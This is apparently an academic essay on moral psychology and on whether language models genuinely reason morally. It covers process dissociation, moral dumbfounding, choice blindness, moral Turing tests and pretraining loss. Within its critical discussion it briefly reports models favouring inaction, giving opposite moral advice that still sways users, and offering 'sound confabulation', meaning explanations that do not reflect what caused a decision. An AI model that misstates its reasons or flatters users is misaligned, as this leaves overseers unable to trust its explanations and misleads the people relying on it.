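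In a congruent dilemma, a person rejects the harm whether they go by outcomes or follow the norm. In an incongruent dilemma, only following the norm leads them to reject it, because going by outcomes leads them to accept it. Subtracting the incongruent rejection rate from the congruent one therefore gives U, the tendency to go by outcomes, and dividing the incongruent rate by 1 − U gives D, the tendency to follow the norm.

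Suppose Ada rejects the harm in 90% of congruent dilemmas and 50% of incongruent ones. Her U is 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40, and her D is 0.50 / 0.60 = 0.83. Ben rejects it in 55% and 50%, so his U is 0.05 and his D is 0.50 / 0.95 = 0.53. The standard dilemmas are all incongruent, so Ada and Ben both approve the harm half the time. In the congruent dilemmas, Ada almost always refuses to smother a baby to spare people hard labour, while Ben is nearly as willing to smother a baby for that reason as to save people's lives.

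A person who cares less about outcomes than someone else can still look more utilitarian. Someone with a U of 0.10 and a D of 0.30 rejects 27% of standard sacrifices, whereas someone with a U of 0.60 and a D of 0.90 rejects 36%. Conway reports a similar pattern in people with psychopathic traits. They score much lower than others on D and somewhat lower on U, so they approve of more sacrifices without caring more about the people saved. People who care a great deal about being moral score higher on both, and the two differences tend to cancel out in standard dilemmas. This explains how Kahane's team could find a link with psychopathic traits but none with impartial concern.

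Experiments also changed each score without changing the other. When Conway and Gawronski gave people a second task that took up some of their attention, U fell and D did not change. When they tried to increase people's empathy, D rose and U did not change. These results fit Greene's *dual-process theory*, in which an emotional aversion to causing harm competes with deliberate reasoning about outcomes.

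However, the scores depend on the equations' assumption that the norm affects the answer only when outcomes have not already determined it. If the norm takes priority instead, the incongruent rate is D and the congruent rate is D + (1 − D)U. Ada and Ben then both have a D of 0.50, while Ada's U is 0.80 and Ben's is 0.10. These equations fit all four rejection rates exactly, as the original ones did. Ada is more sensitive to outcomes than Ben under both versions, but we can't tell from their answers whether she also objects more to causing harm.

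### Telling norms from inaction

In all of these dilemmas, causing harm requires acting, and respecting the norm requires doing nothing. A person who never chooses to act would therefore get a U of 0 and a D of 1, the highest possible score for respecting the norm.

*Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024) explains and reviews the CNI model, which adds dilemmas in which the norm calls for action. In one example, a man is about to fall off the footbridge into the trolley's path. Grabbing his arm would save him, but the trolley would then kill the five people. Someone who follows the norm would refuse to push the stranger in the original case and would grab the man's arm in this one. Someone who avoids acting would also refuse to push the stranger, but would not grab the man's arm.

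Each story in the CNI battery has four versions. In one story, the reader runs a hospital where a student volunteer has caught a contagious virus. The only medication that can stop the virus from spreading would kill her, because she has an immune deficiency. In some versions the virus is deadly to children and old people, and in others it causes only stomach cramps. In two versions, the reader must decide whether to give her the medication. In the other two, she will die unless the reader takes her out of quarantine for treatment at home, which risks spreading the virus.

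C measures how closely a person's answers follow the consequences, N measures how closely they follow the norm, and I measures how strongly the person prefers inaction regardless of the story. A person who chooses inaction in every story gets a C of 0, an N of 0 and an I of 1.

Gawronski and Ng reviewed 67 studies with 16,532 participants. People followed norms more closely when asked whether an act was acceptable than when asked whether they would do it, but they were also more willing to favour action. These differences have opposite effects on answers to standard dilemmas, so those dilemmas can hide them. People who reflect more score higher on sensitivity to consequences (C), as dual-process theory predicts, but the association with sensitivity to norms (N) is even stronger. That is awkward for the theory, because if respect for norms came only from automatic emotion, reflection should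 not be related to it.

Critics found that participants often disagree with the researchers about which consequences and norms a story involves, so high scores on C and N may not show that people are thinking about consequences or norms. Gawronski and Ng reply that the model is meant to measure whether answers conform to a rule, not whether people reach them by following it. This defends the scores, but it also means that they do not identify a mechanism. *Is it fair to kill one to save five* (Conway et al., 2024) similarly describes process dissociation results as patterns of responding, not psychological mechanisms.

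Like process dissociation, the CNI model puts the tendencies in an order that the data cannot confirm, although reversing C and N left all the original findings intact. It also cannot estimate N or I for someone whose answers follow the consequences perfectly. A simpler method, the CAN algorithm, avoids both problems by subtracting one rate of action from another. For example, it measures sensitivity to consequences by how much more often a person acts when the benefits outweigh the harms than when they don't. However, its scores tend to be correlated, so an effect on one can look like an effect on another. Both the CNI model and the CAN algorithm also assume that people respond equally strongly to norms that forbid an act and norms that require one, which may be false.

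Kahane asks a more basic question: what are people doing when they think hard about a dilemma and approve of sacrificing one person to save five? Seeing that five is more than one takes little effort, so the effort may go into overriding a strong feeling against killing. A person might need similar effort to walk away selfishly from a train wreck. The fact that someone deliberated therefore does not show which considerations they were weighing.

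### Reasons given afterwards

Jonathan Haidt argued in 2001 that people's explanations of their moral judgments are often misleading about how they reached them. According to his *social intuitionist model*, a moral verdict usually appears in the mind suddenly, without awareness of having weighed evidence, and people then look for reasons to support it. *Moral judgment as information processing* separates the model's claim that moral reasoning follows the verdict from its claim that intuition or emotion produces the verdict. Evidence for one claim need not support the other.

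Haidt's best-known evidence is *moral dumbfounding*, in which people maintain a verdict after running out of reasons for it. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* describes the original experiment, in which University of Virginia students judged several stories. In one, an adult brother and sister have consensual sex. The researchers wrote the story to exclude harm, and when students mentioned a risk such as deformed children, the interviewer pointed out that the pair had used contraception. At the start, 20% of the students accepted what the siblings did. That share rose only to 32% after the students had failed to justify condemning it.

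That study had just 30 participants and never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. In a follow-up, quoted in a moral psychology course's *lecture 03 handout*, Haidt's team gave half the participants a distracting task. More of the distracted participants became dumbfounded, but their verdicts did not change. We would expect this if the distraction interfered with justifying the verdicts but not with reaching them.

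Some psychologists doubt that participants accept the story as harmless. Edward Royzman and colleagues offered people possible reasons for condemning the siblings, based on harm or social norms, and many people endorsed them. According to the same handout, only 14 participants had no supporting reason, and only 3 of those disapproved. On this account, dumbfounding is very rare.

McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, reply that Royzman's team excluded too many people, and that about half of those exclusions were wrong. Endorsing a reason from a list does not show that the reason produced the verdict. With criteria that wrongly excluded fewer than 10%, some dumbfounding remained. McHugh and colleagues then looked for dumbfounding outside the West. Their participants read three counterarguments to common reasons for condemning an act, then chose whether to say that nothing was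 wrong, that it was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason, or that it was wrong and they could give a reason.

Of 181 Indian participants, 49% admitted having no reason for their judgment of at least one of four stories. For any single story the figure was between 11 and 26%, so dumbfounding was not the usual response. It was most common for the footbridge case, ahead of incest and cannibalism. This makes the result harder to interpret, because pushing the man kills him, which is an obvious reason against it. A participant who could not defend that reason after three counterarguments may still have condemned the act because of it.

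People who can't state a reason for a moral judgment may still have had one. English speakers follow grammatical rules that few of them could state, and people may apply moral principles in the same way.

### Arguing for the opposite view

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, found a more direct way to separate a verdict from its justification. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with moral statements from 1 to 9. Some were general principles, and others concerned issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor e-mail to fight crime and terrorism. A lightly glued slip of paper covered part of the first page. When participants turned the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there, exposing reversed versions of statements they had rated. The ratings stayed in place, so someone who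 had strongly opposed monitoring now appeared to have strongly supported it.

The experimenters asked participants to read some of the statements aloud and explain their ratings. Participants corrected only 47% of the reversed statements, and 69% of them missed at least one reversal. The researchers call this failure to notice *choice blindness*. Participants noticed more often when their opinions were strong, but they still missed about a third of the reversals when their original rating was 1 or 9. At least once, 53% of participants argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view.

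Three raters who did not know the participants' ratings then judged from transcripts what position each person was defending. For unaltered statements, their estimates correlated at 0.59 with the participants' actual ratings. For reversed statements that participants had accepted, they correlated at 0.71 with the ratings the participants now appeared to have given. The arguments fitted views people had never expressed at least as well as views they had expressed, so a listener could not have told from that fit whether an argument explained the original judgment.

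This strongly supports the claim that people can construct moral reasons afterwards, but it doesn't show that they had no reasons when they filled in the survey. They may have considered the question, forgotten their answer and then tried to make sense of the one in front of them. Hall and colleagues also see a problem for the claim that verdicts come from gut feelings, because the reversed statement should have felt wrong to participants who had a strong feeling about the issue.

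### What reasoning can change

The best way to test whether reasoning affects verdicts is to change the reasoning and see whether the verdicts change. Ng, Luke and Gawronski did this in *Thinking About Reasons for One’s Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, which reports three experiments with 917 British participants. People who thought about reasons before choosing followed norms more closely, as measured by N. Reasoning that only justified verdicts people had already reached could not have had this effect. The experiments show that reasoning can influence moral judgment, but they don't show how often people reason before judging when nobody asks them to.

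Reasoning may also affect quick verdicts made much later. McHugh and colleagues think people learn to classify acts as right or wrong partly through practice. Someone may at first apply a principle deliberately, for example by working out why it is unfair to repeat what a friend said in confidence. After doing this many times, the person recognises the wrong at once and may have trouble explaining it. An observer who saw only the latest verdict would call it intuitive, although the person had once reasoned to the same conclusion. Other verdicts that are just as quick and hard to explain may come from disgust or from rules that nobody ever discussed, so neither feature shows whether a verdict originated in reasoning.

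People sometimes invent reasons for their moral judgments, even for opinions they don't hold, but thinking beforehand can also change what they decide, so moral reasoning doesn't always come after the judgment. How often each happens in ordinary life is uncertain, partly because the experiments rely on unusual stories and arranged interruptions.

### People as the standard for machines

These findings make human answers an awkward standard for judging language models. A model that approves of half the sacrifices in a set of standard dilemmas would match both Ada and Ben, who differ in how much they care about outcomes. Matching human answers across all four versions of the CNI stories would be harder, but it would still show only that the model's answers conform to the same rules. Psychologists also have to infer the processes behind the human answers, and they still disagree about what those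 processes are.

People also sometimes fail the standard that Haas and colleagues set for moral competence. Someone who approves of pushing a stranger to his death to save five people may give the same answer as a sincere utilitarian, but only because the stranger's death doesn't bother them. On that occasion, the person shows moral performance without moral competence. No human bases every verdict on morally relevant considerations, so it would be unreasonable to demand that a model do so.

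People sometimes invent reasons for their moral judgments, but this does not show that a model ever bases a verdict on harm or consent. There is also evidence of human moral competence beyond responses to dilemmas. Some people give a kidney to a stranger, and *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* cites research that found higher empathic concern among such donors. A pattern of sacrifice like this is harder to attribute to a shortcut than an answer to a dilemma is, although people can also help others for selfish reasons.

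A useful comparison would give people and models the same stories, changing only one consideration at a time, such as the number of lives at stake or whether someone consented. If people responded to the change in 80% of cases, a model that responded in 75% would be close to the human level on that test, and one that responded in every case would exceed it.

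## What counts as genuine moral reasoning, and does the difference matter?

In 1785 Immanuel Kant described a shopkeeper who charges everyone, even a child, the same fair price. He does this because overcharging would drive customers away, not because he values honesty. In Kant's terms, he acts in accordance with duty but not from duty. A shopkeeper who valued honesty would charge the same prices, so an inspector who saw only the receipts couldn't tell the two apart.

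The difference between an honest shopkeeper and Kant's calculating one might show when they serve a tourist who doesn't know the local prices and will never return or complain. The honest shopkeeper would still charge the usual price, but the calculating one would have no reason to. Philosophers disagree about what the calculating shopkeeper lacks, and they disagree about language models for similar reasons.

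### Four criteria

Under the criterion of *structure*, moral reasoning is genuine if the process behind an answer is organised like the reasoning the answer appears to express. If the shopkeeper tells a customer, "I charge you this because you trust me," the statement is accurate only if the customer's trust helped to determine the price. Henselmans and colleagues' structural version of the facsimile problem relies on this criterion. Applying the criterion requires evidence about what happened between the question and the answer, which behaviour reveals only indirectly.

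The criterion of *sensitivity* concerns which features of a case affect the verdict. Philosophers such as Nomy Arpaly and Julia Markovits hold that people deserve moral credit for a right act when the reasons that moved them are the reasons that made it right. On John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of moral responsibility, as *Against Coercion* (2026) explains, an agent is weakly reasons-responsive if it would recognise and act on a sufficient reason to act differently in at least one other scenario. Kant's shopkeeper easily meets this condition, because he would raise his prices if flour became more expensive. For full responsibility, Fischer and Ravizza also require that the reasons an agent recognises form an understandable pattern and include some moral reasons. To test for sensitivity, an evaluator would compare verdicts across real and imagined cases that differ in one consideration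 at a time.

Alison Hills proposed a criterion of *understanding* in 2009. A child told by a parent that overcharging is wrong can know that it is wrong without understanding why. Suppose it is wrong because it exploits people who can't check the price. On Hills's account, a child who understands this can follow someone else's explanation of it and explain it in their own words. The child can also infer that overcharging is wrong from the fact that it exploits people, and can give that fact as the reason when told only that overcharging is wrong. The child can do both in similar cases, such as selling a sick horse to someone who knows nothing about horses. Paulina Sliwa objects in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* that this account is too narrow. Sliwa defines moral understanding as the ability to know right from wrong, and argues that Hills's account cannot explain why first-hand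 experience matters. Someone who has been cheated may understand what is wrong with cheating better than someone who can recite the explanation.

The criterion of *care* requires feeling, concern for others or a commitment to one's own judgments. Freire and colleagues note that current language models lack moral competence if it requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. Conduct is poor evidence of care because people disagree about which systems could feel anything at all. Freire and colleagues cite a 2020 survey in which 3.39% of professional philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that AI systems of the time were conscious, while 82.42% rejected or leaned against it. In a later survey, AI researchers gave a median probability of 1% that AI systems with subjective experience existed in 2024, and 70% that they would exist by 2100. Nobody has a measurement to check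 these opinions against.

Kant would have denied that genuine moral reasoning requires feeling. He imagines a man so overcome by grief that he no longer sympathises with anyone, but who still helps people because he thinks it is his duty. For Kant, this help has a moral worth that the man's earlier, warm-hearted help lacked.

### Applying the criteria to hard cases

The table applies the criteria to the shopkeeper and to four cases that philosophers have found harder.

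| Case | Structure | Sensitivity | Understanding | Care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kant's shopkeeper | Not if he claims to act from fairness | Only while fairness pays | Possibly | No |
| A machine that looks up stored replies | No | In its answers but not in its process | It gives the right explanations | No |
| A person who defers to a wise friend | Only if they admit to deferring | Through the friend | No | Often |
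| A person who acts well from habit | No reasoning takes place at the time | Yes, if the habit gives way when the case changes | Usually | Usually |
| An agent that weighs the right considerations by an unhuman process | Depends on what has to match | Yes | Yes, if it can also explain its verdicts | Perhaps not |

The philosopher Ned Block described the lookup machine in 1981. Programmers write down every sensible conversation that fits into an hour. When a tester types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next sentence. When the tester replies, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three sentences and types the fourth. It can discuss anything this way, including whether coworkers may bluff in a rehearsal. Block concluded that the machine was no more intelligent than a toaster. The machine could never exist, because there are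 far too many conversations to store. But Block was arguing against definitions of intelligence that mention only behaviour, so he only needed a machine that was possible in principle.

Block's machine is a problem for anyone who defines sensitivity by answers alone. If a tester adds to a story that the coworkers agreed to bluff, the machine's verdict changes as it should. Testing other considerations would not help, because the machine answers correctly in every case. The obvious fix is to require that the considerations affect the answer through the system's own processing. The machine doesn't meet this requirement, because it only matches letters, and the programmer took consent into account when writing the stored reply. Haas and colleagues' definition of moral competence already includes this requirement.

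The machine also displays every ability on Hills's list, because the programmers stored good explanations too. Hills could reply that typing a stored sentence is not drawing a conclusion. That seems right, but then successful explanations alone cannot prove understanding.

A person who defers to a wise friend has a different shortcoming. Suppose Maya describes each moral problem to a friend with excellent judgment and does what the friend says. Her verdicts respond to harm and consent as long as she mentions them to the friend. *Moral Testimony* (Hills 2013) surveys several explanations of why such deference seems odd. There may be no moral knowledge to pass on, or being told may not be a way to get it. Maya may also have reason to use her own understanding, or deferring may damage her character. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* links the worry to Kant, since doing something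 simply because someone said to is not acting from duty. *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* describes Hills's view that a virtuous person is "her own moral compass" and doesn't need to rely on someone else's.

A blog post, *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), accepts that deference gives Maya at best knowledge without understanding. It argues that this may make deference less than ideal, but does not make it bad or show that she would do better to ignore reliable advice. This is persuasive where the outcome matters more than Maya's character. For example, a patient whose treatment depends on her decision would want her to ask for advice.

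MedEthEx, an early medical ethics program, similarly defers to someone else's judgment. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* explains that a medical ethicist trained it on scenarios such as a patient refusing treatment. The ethicist rated how strongly each possible response involved four duties (respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice) and said which response was right. The program then found a rule that explained all of these judgments. It was meant only to predict what that ethicist would advise, and it cannot learn from two trainers who disagree. But unlike Maya, it combines the duties itself, so its steps can match the explanation it gives even though its standard of correctness is the ethicist's opinion.

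Genuine moral conduct can come from habit, without deliberation each time. A nurse who has told patients the truth for twenty years may do so without thinking, in which case there is no reasoning at that moment for an explanation to match. An observer can still ask whether the nurse would stop if a patient had asked not to be told. If the nurse would, the habit still responds to the right considerations, whereas a nurse who would carry on regardless is following a rule that usually gives the right result.

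In Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, Huck believes that helping Jim escape from slavery is wrong, but helps him anyway and thinks himself wicked for it. Arpaly argues that Huck deserves moral credit because he is responding to Jim as a person. If so, someone can act for the right reasons even while concluding that the act is wrong. A criterion that requires a person's explicit reasoning to match the reasons they act on would count Huck's decision to help Jim against him.

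Of the four criteria, sensitivity handles these cases best, as long as the considerations produce the verdict within the system. The others matter for particular purposes. For example, someone who relies on a model's explanations needs the structure to match, and holding a model responsible may require asking whether it can care.

### Must the process be human?

Some philosophers think people judge machines unfairly in these debates. In 2013 Cameron Buckner coined the word "anthropofabulation" for the tendency to judge nonhuman performance against an inflated picture of human competence. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) applies the idea to grammar tests, where researchers might expect near-perfect accuracy from a neural network but excuse people's mistakes. It suggests that researchers either discount the errors a model makes when something interferes with an ability it has,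 or test people under matched conditions and count their errors too. Demanding that a model never lapse in its moral judgments would be unfair in the same way.

Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe a related bias, "mechanistic chauvinism", in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024). This is the assumption that if a model solves a problem differently from people, its solution must lack generality, even when the model performs as well as people or better. Their example is a model that has learned a general method of addition different from the human one. Such a model can add, unlike one that has only memorised a large table of sums and so can't do new ones.

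Such a method is easy to construct. People add 345 and 278 column by column and carry tens. A machine could instead represent each number from 0 to 1,000 by its remainders after division by 7, 11 and 13, since no two of these numbers have the same three remainders. The remainders are 2, 4 and 7 for 345, and 5, 3 and 5 for 278. Adding each pair gives 7, 7 and 12, and the first 7 becomes 0 because 7 divided by 7 leaves no remainder. The number with remainders 0, 7 and 12 is 623, the correct sum.

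This machine really does add, but it makes mistakes that no person would. It gives 199 as the sum of 600 and 600, because its totals start again from 0 after 1,000. A nonhuman process may therefore work well on a wide range of problems and fail unexpectedly on others. That is a good reason to find out how the process works, but not to deny that the machine can add.

The charge of chauvinism succeeds against anyone who requires a model to reason in human steps, but a critic can instead require it to be sensitive to reasons. Suppose a model says that an act is wrong because the patient didn't consent, although consent made no difference to its verdict. The critic would object that the model misstated its reason, and would object to a doctor who did the same. An agent that weighs harm and consent would satisfy the critic, even if it did so by steps nobody has ever used. Researchers try to find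 out whether a given model weighs such considerations by changing features inside it and observing the effect.

Millière and Rathkopf's standard, a robust strategy that generalises, is not quite enough for moral competence. A model might learn a very general strategy for telling people what they want to hear, just as the shopkeeper's strategy of keeping customers happy works with almost all of them. A method that reliably gives the right sum is enough for competence in arithmetic, but moral competence also depends on the basis of the answer.

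Some philosophers argue that language models cannot respond to reasons. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) argues that a learned mapping from inputs to probable outputs fully describes how a model operates, that reasons do not guide those outputs, and that selecting tokens at random does not turn them into choices. Keshet is right about randomness, since a shopkeeper who set prices by rolling dice would not be more responsible for them. But a mathematical mapping can describe a model completely even if considerations play a part in what it does. A complete description of the shopkeeper's nerve cells would not mention customers, though the shopkeeper could still take them into account. Keshet's case therefore depends on the further claim that a model's states have meaning only because people interpret them, while moral responsibility requires meaning that does not depend on outside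 interpretation.

*Against Coercion*, by contrast, suggests that current models already show some responsiveness to reasons, because a system could not handle demanding conversations without tracking what its users want and why. It then asks why a system that can respond to other people's reasons could not respond to its own. The first step is plausible, but Kant's shopkeeper is also good at tracking his customers' reasons, and he is honest only out of self-interest. Evidence that a model can work out what people want is therefore not yet evidence that it gives moral considerations any weight.

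### Are acceptable outputs enough?

Whether acceptable outputs suffice depends on the purpose, since prediction, public trust and truthful description call for different evidence. Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, argues that reliable conduct is enough for deployment. Brophy assumes that language models have no moral understanding or agency, and proposes to judge them by whether they behave as a human moral agent would. Moral competence then becomes a matter of behaviour alone. Brophy lists ten criteria:

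- Moral concordance: the system's outputs stay within the range of defensible human responses.
- Context sensitivity: it notices the morally relevant details of a situation and adjusts to them.
- Normative integrity: it keeps to a coherent set of values and resists biases in its training data.
- Metaethical awareness: it acknowledges reasonable disagreement and the limits of what it knows.
- Systemic resilience: it continues to behave well under attack or stress.
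- Trustworthiness: its performance on the other criteria justifies relying on it.
- Corrigibility: people can correct or retrain it.
- Partial transparency: it gives useful insight into its decisions, even if its statistical workings remain opaque.
- Functional autonomy: it can handle morally important tasks without constant supervision.
- Moral imagination: it finds sound responses to new dilemmas and can criticise unjust norms.

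Brophy uses Huck Finn to illustrate moral imagination. A system trained on texts from the time of American slavery might condemn Huck for helping Jim, and Brophy would like it to be able to reject the norms it learned. Brophy admits that several of these capacities are hard to measure and describes the list as partly aspirational.

Under partial transparency, a system's explanations need not be true accounts of how it decided. Brophy introduces the term "sound confabulation" for an explanation that justifies a decision well without reporting what caused it, and regards such explanations as legitimate because they let people interpret the system, find its faults and trust it. They can help someone judge whether a decision was defensible, but they are badly suited to finding faults. Suppose a driverless bus waits for a late passenger because of the way she is dressed, but gives her apparent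 frailty as the reason. If she was frail, the explanation is sound, and an engineer who reads it will not discover the fault.

Brophy anticipates the objection that simulated ethics is "moral fakery", like an actor playing a virtuous person, and makes four replies. The first is to accept the comparison, provided that the actor reliably does what a virtuous person would do. But that reliability is hard to establish from past behavior. Kant's shopkeeper also does what an honest person would do until he has a chance to cheat a tourist, and nothing in his record before then shows that he will.

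The second reply is that the objection idealises people, who also make up reasons after an intuitive judgment. There is good evidence that people sometimes do this. But if both people and models invent explanations, that is a reason to trust both kinds of explanation less, and it doesn't make a model's verdicts more reliable.

Brophy's other replies are practical. He argues that deployment should depend on whether a system acts safely and fairly, and that insisting on full moral agency would rule out responsible use of systems that companies are already deploying. This is a fair answer to anyone who would require a model to be conscious before deploying it. But it doesn't address an intermediate demand for evidence that the right considerations influence what the model does. An evaluator could ask for that evidence without asking whether the model feels anything. Several of Brophy's criteria,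 such as context sensitivity and moral imagination, already concern how a system behaves in untested situations, where a record of good outputs is weakest as evidence.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 randomly chosen cases without a mistake. If its true error rate were 0.3%, the chance of this happening would be 0.997^1000, or about 5%. An evaluator can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below roughly 0.3%, but only for cases drawn from the same source. If 5% of next year's cases are of a kind missing from the test, the model could get all of them wrong. Its overall error rate would then be at least 5%, and the evaluator would have had no warning of this from the original 1,000 answers.

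New cases may differ from the test in ways that seem trivial. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that language models consistently favoured inaction in moral dilemmas and tended to answer "no" more often than "yes", even when the situation was logically identical. On a test where every right answer was "no", this tendency would have raised their scores. The model may also change. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* found that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next, so one version's good record may not carry over to its successor. Knowing the mechanism would help but would not remove these risks, since a system that weighs consent can still misread a case.

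### What people's ratings show

Much of the evidence that models give acceptable moral answers comes from *moral Turing tests*. Colin Allen and colleagues proposed the basic version, in which judges try to tell a machine's answers to moral questions from a person's. A machine could fail this version by giving noticeably better answers, so Allen's group also proposed a comparative version, in which judges decide whose answers are morally better.

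Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, ran both versions with 286 American adults, who read ten pairs of short passages about why an act was or wasn't wrong. Half of the acts were moral offences, such as robbing someone at gunpoint, and half broke conventions, such as eating in a restaurant with one's fingers. One passage in each pair came from GPT-4, and the other was the best of 68 undergraduates' answers. Participants rated the passages before learning that a computer had written some of them, and only seven had guessed.

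Participants rated GPT-4's passages higher on seven of ten qualities, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness, but not on compassion, emotion or bias. The preferences were moderate. On average, participants judged GPT-4's passage the more intelligent in about three more pairs than the student's, and its author the more virtuous in about one more. These ratings meant that GPT-4 passed the comparative test, but it failed the original one because between 58 and 82% of participants, depending on the pair, correctly identified the computer's passage.

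Other studies compared models with stronger human advisers. Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, showed each of 404 participants one question from an advice column, along with replies from the columnist and ChatGPT. Participants found ChatGPT's replies more balanced, complete and empathetic. Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, compared GPT-4o with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes The Ethicist. Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people in this study judged advice on 50 dilemmas and saw no significant difference in nuance.

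Casual readers may not be the best judges of Appiah's work. In *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, published in Scientific American, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "wrongheaded" to assume that crowd workers' average judgment is more reliable than Appiah's. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, partly addressed this by recruiting academics and clergy with expertise in ethics, along with business students and laypeople, 187 people in all. They asked GPT-4 to imitate Appiah's style and used columns that appeared after the model's release. Participants who rated individual pieces of advice found GPT-4's and Appiah's about equally useful. Among those who chose between the two without knowing the source, laypeople preferred GPT-4 59.6% of the time, students 51.3% and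 experts 55.5%. Only 11 experts made these choices, so their result doesn't rule out a clear preference for either source.

Style probably explains part of the models' success. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply to Aharoni and colleagues, attributes the model's higher ratings to its writing style. The Decoder reports that GPT-4o used more moral and positive language than Appiah, which could account for some but not all of the difference. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that their participants judged the substance and the writing together. Terwiesch told Scientific American that someone skilled at persuasion can also persuade people that their ethical advice is good.

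A model can be persuasive on both sides of the same question. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* reports that an early version of ChatGPT argued both for and against sacrificing one life to save five, depending on how the question was worded. The researchers then showed this advice to American participants. It influenced the judgments of the 767 whose answers they analysed, all of whom had correctly identified both the advice and its source. A reader who saw only one of the replies would have found a well-phrased argument, with no sign that a different wording of the question would have produced the opposite one.

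Ratings also depend on who people think wrote the answer. In a second experiment, Meincke and colleagues divided 642 people into three groups. The first group, before seeing any advice, said they would rather hear from an AI than from a human expert in 27.4% of cases. The second group read both pieces of advice with the sources labelled and found the AI's more useful in 46.8% of cases. The third group read them without labels and found the AI's more useful in 53.7% of cases. The second and third groups answered the same question about the same advice, so the labels alone lowered the AI's share by about seven percentage points. The rise from 27.4% is hard to interpret because the first group answered a different question.

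In *A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026), 230 people judged answers by humans and by two older OpenAI models. Participants received a small payment for each correct guess about the source, and guessed correctly 64% of the time for one model and 71% for the other. After the researchers shortened the first model's answers and added typing errors, accuracy on the most emotionally charged dilemmas fell below 60% but stayed above chance. Participants tended to prefer the AI's answers to those dilemmas, but agreed less with answers they believed an AI had written. The belief may have lowered their agreement, or they may have attributed answers they disliked to a machine.

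These experiments show that models can write moral advice that many people, perhaps including experts, find as good as a respected columnist's, which is good evidence of moral performance. But judges in a moral Turing test try to identify the author, and even a perfect judge would learn nothing about how the author reached the verdict. A model that weighed every relevant consideration could fail because it never makes typing errors, while Block's machine would pass if its programmers had included such errors.

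## Why do the design and training of language models hide the difference?

Judges in a moral Turing test see only the words of an answer, and language model training also works from words. Training therefore cannot favour a model that weighs harm and consent over one that uses a shortcut if both produce the same text.

### Predicting what people write

In pretraining, a model incurs a penalty at each position in a text. The total, called the *loss*, is

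loss = Σₜ −log p(token t | earlier tokens)

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.11, a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, and a probability of 0.1 costs 2.30. The aim of training is to lower the total.

The training loss depends only on the probability the model gives to each actual next word. Suppose a text about the lying coworker reads "you should tell her the" and the next word is "truth". One model might give "truth" a probability of 0.9 because it has worked out that a lie would damage her trust, while another might give it 0.9 because "truth" usually follows those five words. Both models get the same loss on that word, about 0.11.

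Sometimes the best way to predict how a text continues is to work something out. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* gives the example of a mystery novel that breaks off just before the detective names the murderer. A model that can follow the clues will predict the name better than one that can't. The same could be true of an essay that describes an unusual moral problem and stops before the verdict.

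But a model can also predict a verdict by recognising who is writing. The article's author gave 143 words of a colleague's recent piece to a model that had only been through pretraining. The model identified the colleague, although the piece was newer than the model. A model with this ability could recognise an advice columnist who always recommends honesty and predict her answer without considering the case.

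Identifying morally relevant exceptions may also lower a model's training penalty only slightly. Suppose 90 of every 100 texts about lying at work end by recommending honesty, and the other ten involve an exception such as a rehearsed negotiation. A model that always gives honesty a probability of 90% has an average penalty of 0.33 for the verdict, while a model that identified every exception would have a penalty near zero. If each text has 300 tokens with an average penalty of 2, the total is 600, so identifying the exceptions would lower it by about 0.05%. Learning the usual phrasing of advice would lower it far more. Training on enough text can still achieve reductions this small, so pretraining weakly favours responding to consent.

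Human moral writing also contains many reasons that people found only after reaching a verdict. When Hall and colleagues secretly reversed statements in a survey that participants had already answered, many participants argued fluently for the opposite of their own view. Training would treat transcripts of those arguments like any other text. A model that predicts them well has learned how people defend a verdict, which is a different skill from reaching one.

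### Dilemmas the model has already met

The best-known moral dilemmas appear so often in textbooks, lecture notes and forum arguments that a language model has many chances to learn them. UAB Reporter exaggerates how much models retain when it says they have essentially memorised the internet, including experts' moral test questions and the commentary on the answers. Psychologists wrote many of these questions to reveal human biases and errors, and they could usually assume that participants hadn't studied the literature first.

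Recall can pass for reasoning because published commentary on moral dilemmas contains the reasoning as well as the verdicts. Philosophers have argued for decades about why many people would divert a trolley to save five people, killing one, but would not push a stranger off a footbridge to save the same number. They discuss the number of lives, the difference between intending a death and foreseeing it, and the wrong of using a person as a tool. A model that reproduces this material can list the considerations, raise an objection and reach a balanced conclusion. Asking it for reasons as well as a verdict would only lead it to reproduce more of the material.

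Developers can delete exact copies of test questions from the training text, but paraphrases and discussions of similar cases will remain. A model's use of them can be reasonable. People also approach a new problem by comparing it with one they have thought about before, and seeing that two cases are alike in the ways that matter is part of reasoning well. The comparison goes wrong when the likeness is superficial. Suppose the person on the footbridge is a stunt performer who has agreed to be pushed and will land safely in a net that also stops the trolley. Pushing the performer would kill nobody, so a model that repeats the standard discussion of killing one to save five has answered a different question.

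### Arithmetic, where the right method is known

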